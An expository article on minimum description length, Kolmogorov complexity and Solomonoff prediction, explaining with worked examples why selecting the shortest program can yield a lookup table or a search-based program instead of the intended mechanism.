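# Minimum description length as a criterion for choosing programs, and where it fails to select the intended one

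## Programs, description length and the intended solution

Minimum description length (MDL) is a criterion for choosing among hypotheses that account for the same data. It selects the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen published the first version in 1978, and statisticians use its descendants to decide, for instance, how many parameters a model should have. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can shorten the table considerably by writing the coefficients of the second-degree polynomial that expresses Newton's law, then the heights, and then only the deviations of the measured times from the predicted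 ones. The polynomial takes far fewer bits to write down than it saves in recording the times.

Polynomials are a narrow family of hypotheses. In its idealised form, the criterion allows any computer program as a hypothesis and selects the shortest one that reproduces the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A designer who chooses programs by length usually has a particular mechanism in mind, but when any program is allowed, the shortest one may work by a different mechanism. This difficulty is mostly hidden when the hypotheses are polynomials.

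### Programs as strings of bits

The standard model of a computer in this field is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can take a coded description of any other machine, along with an input for it, and produce the same output that machine would. An ordinary computer running software does the same, except that its memory is limited. For a given universal machine, a program is a finite string of zeros and ones that the machine reads as input, and the program's length is the number of those digits.

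For lengths to be comparable, the machine must be able to detect where a program ends. If 0, 00 and 000 are all codewords, the sequence 0000 could be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. A prefix-free code avoids this because no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give an example with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the numbers 1 to 4. The sequence 0111100 can then only be read as 1421. One way to mark where an n-bit string ends is to put n ones and a zero in front of it, which gives 2n + 1 bits in total. Encoding the string's length this way instead, and putting the result in front of the string, gives about n + 2 log n + 1 bits (using base-2 logarithms). For a string of 10,000 bits, this adds about 28 bits.

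Prefix-free codes also satisfy the Kraft inequality: the sum of 2^(−l) over all codewords, where l is the codeword's length in bits, is at most 1. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses begins with a given codeword of l bits with probability 2^(−l). No sequence can begin with two different codewords of the same prefix-free code, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

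Let U be a universal machine whose halting programs form a prefix-free set. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Two 10,000-bit strings from Grünwald's tutorial show how much K can vary among strings of the same length. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. A longer string with the same pattern needs a longer program only because the repeat count has more digits, so K grows like log n. The second string records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, its shortest program is a print instruction followed by the whole string.

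A counting argument explains the second case. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so most long strings have no short program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the bound that, among strings of n bits, the share with K(x) < n − k is less than 2^(−k). Fewer than one 10,000-bit string in a thousand therefore has a program shorter than 9,990 bits. A partly regular string can be partly compressed. For tosses of a biased coin that lands on 0 four times as often as on 1, K is roughly 0.72 bits per toss, or about 7,200 bits for 10,000 tosses, although no rule determines any single toss.

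Conditional complexity accounts for information that is already available. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) imagine a sequence that repeats a single picture with a complexity of about a million bits. The sequence also has a complexity of about a million bits. Given one copy of the picture, the sequence's conditional complexity drops to a small constant, because the program only has to copy its input repeatedly.

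The definition extends to functions. The complexity of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) from x, for every x. This version is the relevant one for programs that answer questions or classify pictures. Because the question is given as input, the complexity includes only the length of the rule for getting from question to answer.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in. The simplicity prior gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2^(−L). Because the programs are prefix-free, the weights add up to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, so they can be treated as probabilities. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Rathmanner and Hutter write the prior for a hypothesis ν as 2^(−K(ν)). They present it as reconciling two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to discard no theory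 that fits the observations, since every computable hypothesis keeps some weight, and Ockham's preference for the simplest, since the weight falls as complexity rises. When every candidate reproduces the data exactly, the data don't change their relative weights, so the shortest program is also the most probable single program.

Three people reached these ideas independently. Solomonoff (1964) wanted a theory of prediction. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* assigns prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 paper, Kolmogorov (1968) sought a measure of information based on the theory of algorithms. Gregory Chaitin's paper followed in 1969. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*,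 Solomonoff's work received little attention until Kolmogorov began to refer to it in 1968, by which time the ideas were already becoming known under Kolmogorov's name. The obituary also reports that Rissanen traced MDL to Solomonoff's idea, which Rissanen had set out to apply to classical statistics.

### Changing the machine, and why nobody can compute K

K depends on the universal machine, and therefore on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that the two complexities of x differ by at most C for every string x. The proof uses a translator between the languages. For example, a Java-to-LISP translator written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for x, is a LISP description of x. It is longer than the Java program by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. A translator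 in the other direction gives the opposite bound.

How much this helps depends on the size of the data. If the translator takes 50,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but it can determine which of two programs a few thousand bits long counts as shorter. Grünwald raises the same objection about small samples, and theorists still dispute which machine, if any, should be the reference.

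There is also no program that computes K(x) for every x. If there were, a second program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. The second program has some fixed length c, and specifying m takes at most about 2 log m bits. If m is one million, the program and m together describe the printed string in about c + 40 bits, but that string has no description shorter than a million bits. Whatever c is, a large enough m gives a contradiction.

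One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. Grünwald and Vitányi's 2008 survey quotes the statisticians Barron and Cover: "You know, but you do not know you know." Practical MDL avoids this problem by restricting the hypotheses to families such as polynomials or Markov chains (models in which the next symbol depends only on the last few), for which a computer can find the shortest description or come close to it.

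### What the data leave open

Suppose the data pair the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 with the outputs 2, 4, 6, 8. A program that doubles its input fits, and so does one that computes 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), since the added product is zero at all four inputs. At n = 5 the first gives 10 and the second gives 34. A fifth data point would eliminate one of them, but another factor in the product would give a new rival, and this is true however many points are added. Grünwald and Vitányi remark in the 2004 paper that checking a program against a target function would mean comparing the two on infinitely many arguments.

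Two programs that agree on every possible input can still compute their answers differently. Rathmanner and Hutter note that infinitely many different machines carry out any given task. These machines can differ in far more than padding. The intended program is the one that has the mechanism the designer wants and behaves as the designer wants on inputs outside the data. The data fully determine neither the mechanism nor this behaviour. Description length chooses among the programs that fit the data, but it reflects the designer's wishes only to the extent that they have shaped the data or the language the programs are written in.

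Much of the argument about MDL as a way of choosing programs turns on a comparison of three kinds:

- A **lookup program** stores the observed inputs with their answers.
- A **property-encoding program** contains a test for a required property and searches for an output that passes it.
- The **intended program** reaches its output by the mechanism that the designer had in mind.

"Property-encoding" is a descriptive label and not an established term.

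Sorting illustrates the differences. Suppose the data are lists of numbers, each paired with its sorted version, and the designer intends merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. A lookup program stores the example lists and their answers, so it grows with every example and returns nothing useful for a list it has not stored. A property-encoding program generates the possible orderings of the input one after another and stops at the first in which no number is smaller than the one before it. It can be very short, since it needs little beyond the test and a loop. The imaginary program in the proof that K is uncomputable similarly ran through strings until one passed a test.

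The ordering search and merge sort return the same answer on every list, so no amount of data about sorted lists could distinguish them, but their running times could. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 77 years to go through them all. Merge sort sorts the same list with fewer than a hundred comparisons.

### Evaluators and two kinds of budget

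An evaluator is a procedure that decides whether an output, or a whole program, is acceptable. For sorting, an exact evaluator is easy to write. It checks that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second check, the evaluator is approximate, meaning that it sometimes accepts bad outputs or rejects good ones. This one would accept 1, 2, 3 as the sorted version of any list. The designer may use an evaluator from outside to judge candidate programs, and a property-encoding program contains one as its test. If this inner test is exact, the ordering search is slow but gets the right answer, whereas if it is approximate, the search may stop at a wrong output that passes.

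The term "resource-bounded", often applied to versions of K or MDL, can refer to either of two limits. The search budget is the computation the learner can use to find a program. The run budget is the computation the selected program can use each time it runs. The definition of K limits neither, because it takes the minimum over all programs, however hard they are to find and however long they take to halt.

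A program that takes a lot of computation to find may take little to run, and the reverse is also true. A learner that looked for a 100-bit program by trying every string of that length would face about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, but the program it found might finish in a millisecond. Anyone can write the ordering search in minutes, but it is hopeless to run on a list of twenty. When practitioners of MDL keep to polynomials or Markov chains, they do so mainly to limit the computation needed to find a model.

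Levin complexity, a computable variant of K, penalizes slow programs by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. The speed prior likewise gives less weight to programs that are longer or slower. A tight enough limit on running time excludes the ordering search, however short it is. A tight search budget restricts which programs the learner finds, without specifically targeting slow ones. The best program found may be neither the shortest that fits the data nor the intended one.

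## How choosing the shortest description favours simple explanations

When every candidate program reproduces the data exactly, MDL only has to compare the programs' lengths. Most real data contain noise, however, and a hypothesis that follows the noise more closely takes more bits to write down. MDL settles this trade-off by minimizing the length of a two-part code,

L(H) + L(D|H)

where the first part describes the hypothesis H and the second describes the data D given H.

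### A thousand coin tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Recording each toss with one bit takes 1,000 bits. A hypothesis about the coin can shorten this record because every probability distribution corresponds to a code. If a hypothesis assigns probability p to an outcome, some prefix-free code describes it in −log p bits, up to rounding (log is again to base 2, and ln below is the natural logarithm). Grünwald gives two reasons for measuring L(D|H) with this code. If the hypothesis is true, no other code is shorter on average. And with any other code lengths, there would be some pair of hypotheses for which MDL would select the false one over the true one on every large sample.

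Under the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, a head takes 0.152 bits and a tail takes 3.322 bits. The 900 heads and 100 tails together take about 469 bits. Fractions of a bit make sense because the code describes the whole sequence at once.

The description also has to include the number 0.9. Stating the exact count of heads would take about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possible counts. A less precise value takes fewer bits. If the code only allows probabilities about 0.03 apart (one divided by the square root of 1,000), there are about 32 of them, and specifying one takes 5 bits. The nearest allowed value is then at most 0.016 from 0.9, which lengthens the description of the tosses by about two bits at worst. In general, each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits to describe when there are n observations. The biased-coin hypothesis needs about 474 bits in all, less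 than half the length of the literal record.

MDL adds a parameter only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than the parameter takes to state. A first-order Markov chain, for example, gives heads one probability after a head and another after a tail, and stating these two parameters takes about 10 bits. If the tosses are independent, the extra parameter shortens the description of the data by less than one bit on average, so MDL keeps the plain biased coin. If tails came in long runs, the same parameter could save dozens of bits, and MDL would choose the Markov chain.

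| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| First-order Markov chain | 10 | 468 | 478 |
| Lookup program | at least 1,000 | 0 | at least 1,000 |

The lookup program leaves nothing further to describe, but only because the 1,000 bits are now in the hypothesis instead of the data. Grünwald gives another example, a Markov chain of order 999 that starts from the first 999 tosses and gives the last toss probability 1. A statistician who looked only at fit would choose this chain, since it gives the observed sequence probability 1.

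Choosing the shortest description favours simple explanations only if the code is fixed before the data come in. Grünwald points out that anyone who has seen the data can invent a code that encodes the observed sequence as a single 1.

Choosing the shortest description also penalizes hypotheses that are too simple. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider n points of which all but one lie exactly on a parabola. If each number takes d bits, describing the data with the parabola and its one exception takes 5d bits. A straight line through two of the points takes nd bits, because the other points must be described separately, and so does a polynomial that passes through every point. The parabola therefore gives the shortest description when there are more than five points.

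When a program assigns labels to given inputs, only the labels need to be described. A lookup program for 100,000 yes-or-no labels takes at least 100,000 bits. A 1,000-bit program that gets every label right is at least 99,000 bits shorter. If a 1,000-bit program instead gets 1% of the labels wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 8,100 bits, for a total of about 9,100. MDL would select an error-free program over this one only if it were less than about 8,100 bits longer.

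Counting exceptions goes wrong when the data contain only positive examples. Vitányi and Li imagine learning English from the Oxford English Dictionary. The grammar that accepts every string of letters is extremely short and has no exceptions, so a learner that counted only rules and exceptions would choose it. A proper two-part code also has to specify which accepted strings are in the dictionary, and this grammar does not shorten that part.

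### Separating the pattern from the noise

The idealised criterion replaces both code lengths with Kolmogorov complexities and minimizes K(H) + K(D|H). This makes the description as short as possible, but it removes the distinction that the coin example relied on. Vitányi and Li show that two useless hypotheses always reach the minimum, which is K(D) up to a constant. One is an empty hypothesis, which leaves all the data to be described separately, and the other contains the data, possibly in compressed form, so nothing is left to describe.

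If a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, the fair-coin hypothesis gives this a probability of 2^(−1000), so the probability code needs 1,000 bits. But a program can print 1,000 heads in about 17 bits plus a constant, whichever hypothesis it receives. The idealised criterion therefore cannot separate a fair coin from a biased one on these data, although the probabilities make the choice obvious.

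One remedy is to consider only hypotheses for which the data are typical. Data are typical for H if no program describes them in many fewer bits than the probability code for H does. The method then selects the simplest of these hypotheses that reach the minimum total description length. For 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the fair coin is excluded because its code needs 1,000 bits, while a 474-bit description exists. The biased coin remains, and it is simpler than any hypothesis that also contains the order of the tosses.

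### Refined MDL

The weak point of the two-part code is L(H). The length of a hypothesis can be small in one code and large in another, and the first MDL papers gave little practical guidance on which to use. Refined MDL avoids encoding individual hypotheses when they belong to a family with adjustable parameters, such as all biased coins. It gives the whole family one code, based on the normalized maximum likelihood distribution:

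P(D) = max over θ of P(D|θ), divided by the sum of the same maximum over every possible data set

Here θ stands for the parameters, and the numerator is the probability of the data under the best-fitting member of the family. Over all possible data sets, these maximum probabilities add up to more than 1, so the denominator scales them down to proper probabilities. Taking −log gives a code length with two terms. The first measures how well the best member fits the data. The second, the logarithm of the denominator, measures how well the family can fit all possible data sets. This complexity term does not depend on which data set is observed.

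*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) shows that for the coin family the complexity term stays within a constant of half of log n. For 1,000 tosses it is about 5.3 bits. The total is again about 474 bits, but no one has to choose how precisely to write the parameter.

Two families with the same number of parameters can have different complexity terms. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two laws from psychophysics that relate a physical quantity such as light intensity to perceived brightness. Stevens's law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), each with added noise. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials. Its complexity term is larger because it can fit more patterns, so refined MDL selects Fechner's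 law when the two fit equally well.

Code length can also be read as accumulated prediction error, so a model family gives the data a short code if a forecaster using it could have predicted them well as they arrived. Suppose a forecaster predicts each toss from the earlier ones, giving heads a probability of (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1). The error on each toss is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual result, and the errors total about 474 bits over the 1,000 tosses.

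Refined MDL still requires some choices. The sum in the denominator is infinite for many families, including normal distributions with an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos handle such cases with a "luckiness function", which the statistician has to supply and which gives some parameter values more weight than others. Comparing infinitely many families also requires a code for naming the family. When the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, they have no shared set of parameters, and each program's length in some chosen language counts directly. The result therefore depends on the language, a dependence that refined MDL removes for coins and polynomials.

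### A bound on the error of short programs

Compression is useful to a designer mainly if the selected program also does well on new inputs. In 1987, Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a result that connects compression to performance on new inputs. Suppose a fixed process draws n labelled examples independently from one distribution, and the designer finds a program of L bits that gets all n right. The following argument puts an upper limit on the program's error rate, which is the share of new inputs from the same distribution that it gets wrong.

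1. Take a program whose error rate is above some number ε. It gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability below (1 − ε)^n. This is at most e^(−εn).
2. Choose a small overall probability of failure, δ, and allot each program of L bits the share δ × 2^(−L). Setting e^(−εn) equal to this share gives ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.
3. By the Kraft inequality, the numbers 2^(−L) for all programs add up to at most 1. The chance that any program at all fits the n examples while its error rate is above its own ε is therefore at most δ.

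With probability at least 1 − δ, every program of L bits that fits all the examples thus has

error rate ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

For 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error rate is about 0.7% for a program of 1,000 bits, 6.9% for one of 10,000 bits, and 69% for a lookup program of 100,000 bits. Tossing a coin would get only half of the yes-or-no labels wrong, so the 69% limit gives no assurance about the lookup program.

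There are few short programs, so there are few chances for a bad one to fit the examples by luck. This is a reason to prefer short programs even without assuming that the world is simple. A 10,000-bit program may be perfectly accurate, but 100,000 examples are weaker evidence for it than for a 1,000-bit program that fits them equally well.

An old complaint about Occam's razor, in the words of the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, is "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald replies that preferring simple models on small samples is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. His example is data that follow the exponential function plus noise. No polynomial equals the exponential function, but a learner that uses MDL to choose among polynomials picks higher degrees as the data accumulate, and over a fixed interval its choices approach the true curve. With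 few data points, a high-degree polynomial that fitted them perfectly would probably predict very badly.

### Solomonoff's bound and the shortest program

The Occam bound requires independent examples, but Solomonoff proved a result for sequences in which each symbol may depend on all the earlier ones. It requires only that a computer can calculate the probabilities of the process μ that generates the sequence. His predictor, M, mixes the predictions of all programs, weighted by the simplicity prior, rather than selecting one program.

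After a sequence x, let μ(0|x) be the true probability that the next bit is 0, and M(0|x) the probability that the mixture gives. In the form that Vitányi and Li present, the theorem is:

sum over all predictions of the expected value of (M(0|x) − μ(0|x))² ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

The sum has infinitely many terms, but the bound on the right is finite. If the shortest description of the process takes 1,000 bits, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 347. Fewer than 35,000 predictions can then have an expected squared error above 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 between the two probabilities.

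The limit is finite because the mixture includes μ itself with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives. A code based on the mixture is therefore never more than about K(μ) bits longer than one based on μ, the true process. Each inaccurate prediction adds to this extra length, on average by at least an amount proportional to the squared error, so large errors cannot continue indefinitely.

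Vitányi and Li illustrate the predictor with a sequence of decimal digits that alternates between the digits of π and random digits. The predictor eventually assigns near certainty to the correct digits of π, and a probability of about 1/10 to each of the ten digits in the random positions.

A mixture of hypotheses can predict better than its most probable member. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3, with probability 2/3, or 2/3, with probability 1/3. The most probable hypothesis gives heads a 1/3 chance on the next toss, but the best prediction is the average weighted by probability, which is 4/9. A guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture therefore does not necessarily hold for the shortest program, which is what MDL selects.

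Vitányi and Li prove that the shortest program also predicts well if the sequence is random with respect to μ, meaning that it passes every computable test for being a typical product of that process. As the observed part of such a sequence grows, among continuations of a fixed length, the one that adds the fewest bits to the shortest program is also the most probable, with a probability that approaches 1. The sequences that meet this condition have a total probability of 1 under μ, so exceptions are rare when μ generates the data. For sequences that are not typical, prediction from the shortest program can be wrong, because that program's weight can differ from the combined weight of all programs by a factor that grows without limit.

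Atypical data also affect which hypothesis MDL selects. If a fair coin happens to land tails n times in a row, MDL selects the hypothesis that the coin always lands tails. A Bayesian with a suitable prior could still favour the fair coin. Vitányi and Li add that, with some overstatement, when the data match a complex true hypothesis perfectly, ideal MDL treats them as the product of a simpler hypothesis with measuring errors, and so selects what they call the "false simple" hypothesis. A run of a thousand tails hardly ever happens by accident, but data can easily be atypical by design, for instance when a designer hand-picks the cleanest examples.

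### Accuracy without the intended mechanism

These results concern predictions about further data from the same source. The derivations don't depend on how a program arrives at its output, so the results apply equally to intended and unintended programs that fit the data. If the intended program takes 1,000 bits and an unintended one takes 900, MDL selects the unintended one. For 100,000 examples, the limits on their error rates are 0.70% and 0.63% respectively, so the unintended program also has the slightly better guarantee.

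With 99% probability, both limits hold, so the two programs disagree on at most about 1.3% of the inputs that the distribution produces. But they may disagree every time on inputs that it rarely produces. A kind of input that comes up once in a million draws has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 examples. A program that is wrong on all such inputs and no others has an error rate of 0.0001%, far below the limit. The average error rate is therefore the wrong measure for a designer who cares mostly about unusual situations.

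Solomonoff's theorem still applies when the source changes, since a computable process can follow one rule for a million steps and another afterwards. But describing when and how the rule changes adds to K(μ). The theorem also limits only the total error, so much of the error can occur right after the change, when the predictor has seen no data from the new rule.

The Occam bound also measures accuracy against the labels supplied, so if a flawed evaluator produced them, a program that reproduces the evaluator's mistakes counts as accurate. The bound applies to any short program the learner finds, but it does not show whether trained neural networks tend to find short programs.

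### Changing the machine can reverse the ranking

Every program length in these results is relative to a universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two programs that fit a run of ten zeros. One prints zeros forever, and the other prints ten zeros followed by endless ones. Suppose that the all-zeros program takes 10 bits on machine U and the switching program takes 25. A machine V that works exactly like U, except that it swaps these two programs, is still universal. If we count only these two programs, the simplicity prior on U favours another zero by 2^15 to 1, or about 33,000 to 1. On V it favours a one by the same odds.

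Neth calls such machines "natural" and "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. We can prefer the first claim for its simplicity only if we have a reason to treat "green" as the basic word. Similarly, the simplicity prior gives us a reason to expect another zero only if we have a reason to prefer U to V.

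Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the disagreement fades as data accumulate. By the invariance theorem, the priors for any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, so their predictions converge except on a set of sequences with probability zero. An eleventh zero, for example, would eliminate the switching program and correct V. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but notes that it does not help after any particular finite number of emeralds.

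The reply is weaker still when the aim is to choose a mechanism. For example, the ordering search and merge sort both sort every list correctly, so additional data cannot change which has the shorter description. That depends on the language. The search is shorter in a language with a built-in instruction for "try candidates until one passes this test", while merge sort can be shorter in a language with a built-in instruction for "split, solve the halves and merge".

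The Occam bound is less vulnerable to this objection because it holds for any prefix-free code that the designer fixes before seeing the examples, including the one for V. A poor choice of language can make the bound too loose to be useful, since the accurate programs may all be long in that language, but the bound still holds.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Rathmanner and Hutter write that Solomonoff's work arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. One tempting argument for Occam's razor is that Solomonoff's predictor prefers simple hypotheses and provably converges to the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

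The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in a 2016 article that this argument does not justify Occam's razor. In Bayesian terms, Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture over processes that a computer can in a certain sense approximate, and the proof of convergence assumes that such a process generates the data. On this reading, preferring simplicity amounts to assuming computability. The theorem then shows only that a method built for computable sources succeeds on computable sources, so using it to defend Occam's razor is circular.

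Computability seems to be a very weak assumption, much weaker than assuming polynomials or Markov chains, and the theorem is a strong result about prediction. But many priors that give every computable process some weight also converge, including priors that rank the processes in a peculiar order. So convergence alone doesn't single out the shortest program as the one to believe.

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, but its defenders usually reply that one can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth's own objection is that this reply undermines the earlier claim that different machines eventually lead to the same predictions.

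The argument rests on a construction by Hilary Putnam from 1963. For any computable prior p, the construction builds a sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below ½, and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence because it can compute p. Yet p never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½, however many bits came before, and it gives the whole sequence probability zero. So for every computable prior, there is at least one computable sequence that it can never learn to predict.

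Two approximations can fail to learn different sequences. Neth gives the example of a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Putnam's construction produces the all-zeros sequence for this prior. Another computable prior may give that sequence probability 1. After a million zeros, the fair-coin prior still gives the next zero a probability of ½, while the other prior gives it probability 1. Neth also draws on a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

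One could accept only approximations that agree on what is impossible, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was appealing because it ruled out none. Another defence is that one really believes the uncomputable prior and uses the approximation only to report it. Neth doubts that this makes sense for a person or a machine, since plausibly any physical system can represent and act on only a computable prior.

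The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants a prior that is both universal and usable. It matters little for practical MDL, whose users already make substantive assumptions when they restrict the hypotheses to polynomials or Markov chains. But it means that a designer who searches for short programs with limited computation can't use the convergence theorem to justify an arbitrary choice of language.

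### When no candidate is true

If one of the candidates generated the data, two-part MDL is fairly safe. Grünwald reports that for a wide variety of models, including Markov chains of every order, any fixed code leads MDL to the true hypothesis once the sample is large enough. In practice, often none of the candidates generated the data. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* constructs a problem of this kind in which MDL keeps choosing a bad classifier however much data it receives.

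The construction has one good classifier and an endless list of bad ones. Suppose the good classifier gets 20% of inputs wrong and each bad one gets 35% wrong. Hard inputs make up 70% of the total. Every bad classifier is correct on easy inputs, but on a hard input each is correct half of the time, independently of the others. Naming the kth classifier on the list takes about log k bits.

With 100,000 examples, about 70,000 are hard. A given bad classifier gets all of them right by luck with a probability of about 2^(−70,000). Because the list is endless, some bad classifier will do this, and the first is probably around position 2^70,000. Naming it takes about 70,000 bits, and it leaves no errors to describe. The good classifier takes only a few bits to name, but it makes about 20,000 errors, and saying where they are takes about 72,200 bits. MDL therefore picks the bad classifier. Both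 totals grow in proportion to the sample, so more data never reverses the choice. Grünwald and Langford prove that the gap in error rates can come arbitrarily close to about 0.16, which happens when the good classifier's error rate is 20%.

The cause is the code for the errors, which is based on a model in which a classifier's errors fall at random with the same probability on every input. No model of this kind describes how these data arise. The Occam bound still holds. For a classifier of 70,000 bits that fits all 100,000 examples, it allows an error rate of up to 48.5%, and the actual rate is 35%. A version of the bound for classifiers that make some errors would limit the good classifier's error rate to about 21%. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner approaches the best available error rate if it minimizes an Occam bound of this sort instead of the description length.

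The result covers only some versions of MDL. It also needs an infinite list of classifiers whose description lengths grow very slowly, since the lucky classifiers in a finite list eventually run out. Still, a designer whose labels contain mistakes could plausibly face a similar situation. The intended program then fails to match some of the labels, like the good classifier, and has to compete with longer programs that match them all.

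Grünwald and Roos note that unmodified MDL and Bayesian methods can both do badly when all the models are wrong but some are useful. One repair, the Safe Bayesian method, multiplies the data term by a factor of at most 1, learned from the data, so that a perfect fit counts for less relative to the length of the hypothesis. In the example with 100,000 labels, any factor below about 0.97 would give the good classifier the smaller total.

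## Short programs that state a requirement and search for an answer

Stating what an answer must satisfy often takes fewer words than explaining how to find one. Description length counts only a program's text, so a program can be shorter if it states the requirement and searches for an answer. A simple theorem puts an upper bound on how long such a program needs to be.

### An answer is hardly more complex than the test for it

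Let P be a decidable property of strings, meaning that some program halts on every string and correctly reports whether the string has the property. Write K(P) for the length of the shortest program that does this, and suppose that at least one string has the property. The following procedure finds one:

1. Go through all strings in order, shorter ones first.
2. Run the test for P on each.
3. Print the first string that passes, and halt.

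Only the test changes from one property to another. The loop around it takes a fixed number of bits, c, so the string x that it prints satisfies

K(x) ≤ K(P) + c

Textbooks usually write O(1) in place of c. The bound is a special case of the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), which holds up to a constant for every computable function f and appears in Hutter's 2007 encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic information theory*. Here f is the search and x is the text of the test.

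A 61-character Python program can count up from 2^999, test each number by trial division, and print the first prime it finds. At eight bits per character, the program describes a 1,000-bit prime in 488 bits. By the counting argument for random strings, fewer than one in 700 primes of that size has a program shorter than 980 bits. The search finds an unusually simple prime because the order in which it tries numbers helps define the answer.

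The bound depends on the length of the test, which can be much greater than the length of a statement of the property. The property "K(x) is at least a million" takes one line to state. Only finitely many strings lack it, so a program can test for it by storing a list of them. But since every string with the property is complex, the bound implies that any test for the property takes at least about a million bits. The property doesn't have to be decidable for the search to work. If the test halts on every string with the property but may run forever on strings without it, the search can run the tests in parallel, so that an endless test doesn't hold up the others.

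The same construction works for functions. Let P(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable answer to x, and suppose that every x has at least one. Then the function

f(x) = the first y for which P(x, y) holds

has a complexity of at most K(P) + c, however many questions it has to answer. To find a factor of a large number, for example, a program only needs a division test and a loop. The fast factoring methods that cryptographers study take thousands of lines of code.

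If several answers meet the requirement, the search returns the first one it finds, which may not be the answer in the data. This doesn't matter to a designer who judges programs only with an evaluator. But if the program has to reproduce the recorded answers, picking one out of N acceptable answers takes about log₂ N more bits per example, or 200,000 bits for 100,000 examples with four acceptable answers each. A long program that predicts the recorded answers directly could then give a shorter total description.

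### Does specifying a problem specify its solution?

Participants in an old forum discussion of *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* disagreed about what this bound means. One argued that an agent with a very simple goal, such as filling the universe with pleasure, would produce an enormously complex future because it would need interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and much else. The other side replied that these things are difficult, which is not the same as complex. If the set of possible outcomes is finite, a program can check every outcome and pick the one that scores highest. On this view, specifying a problem also specifies its solution, so the complexity of the chosen outcome is at most the complexity of the goal plus that of the set of outcomes, plus a constant.

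The first participant answered that an actual civilization that had conquered a galaxy would take many bits to describe, because it would have faced limits of time and space and the galaxy would have supplied much of the detail. Another objection was that simple problems can have complex solutions. For example, the sine function is zero at every multiple of π, including multiples that take a million digits to write down. The other side then narrowed its claim to say that no simple problem has only complex solutions. For decidable properties, this is the bound above.

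The four-colour theorem has a proof with a short description, even though all its known proofs are very long. The theorem can be stated briefly, so a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of the theorem is also short, and that program describes the proof it finds.

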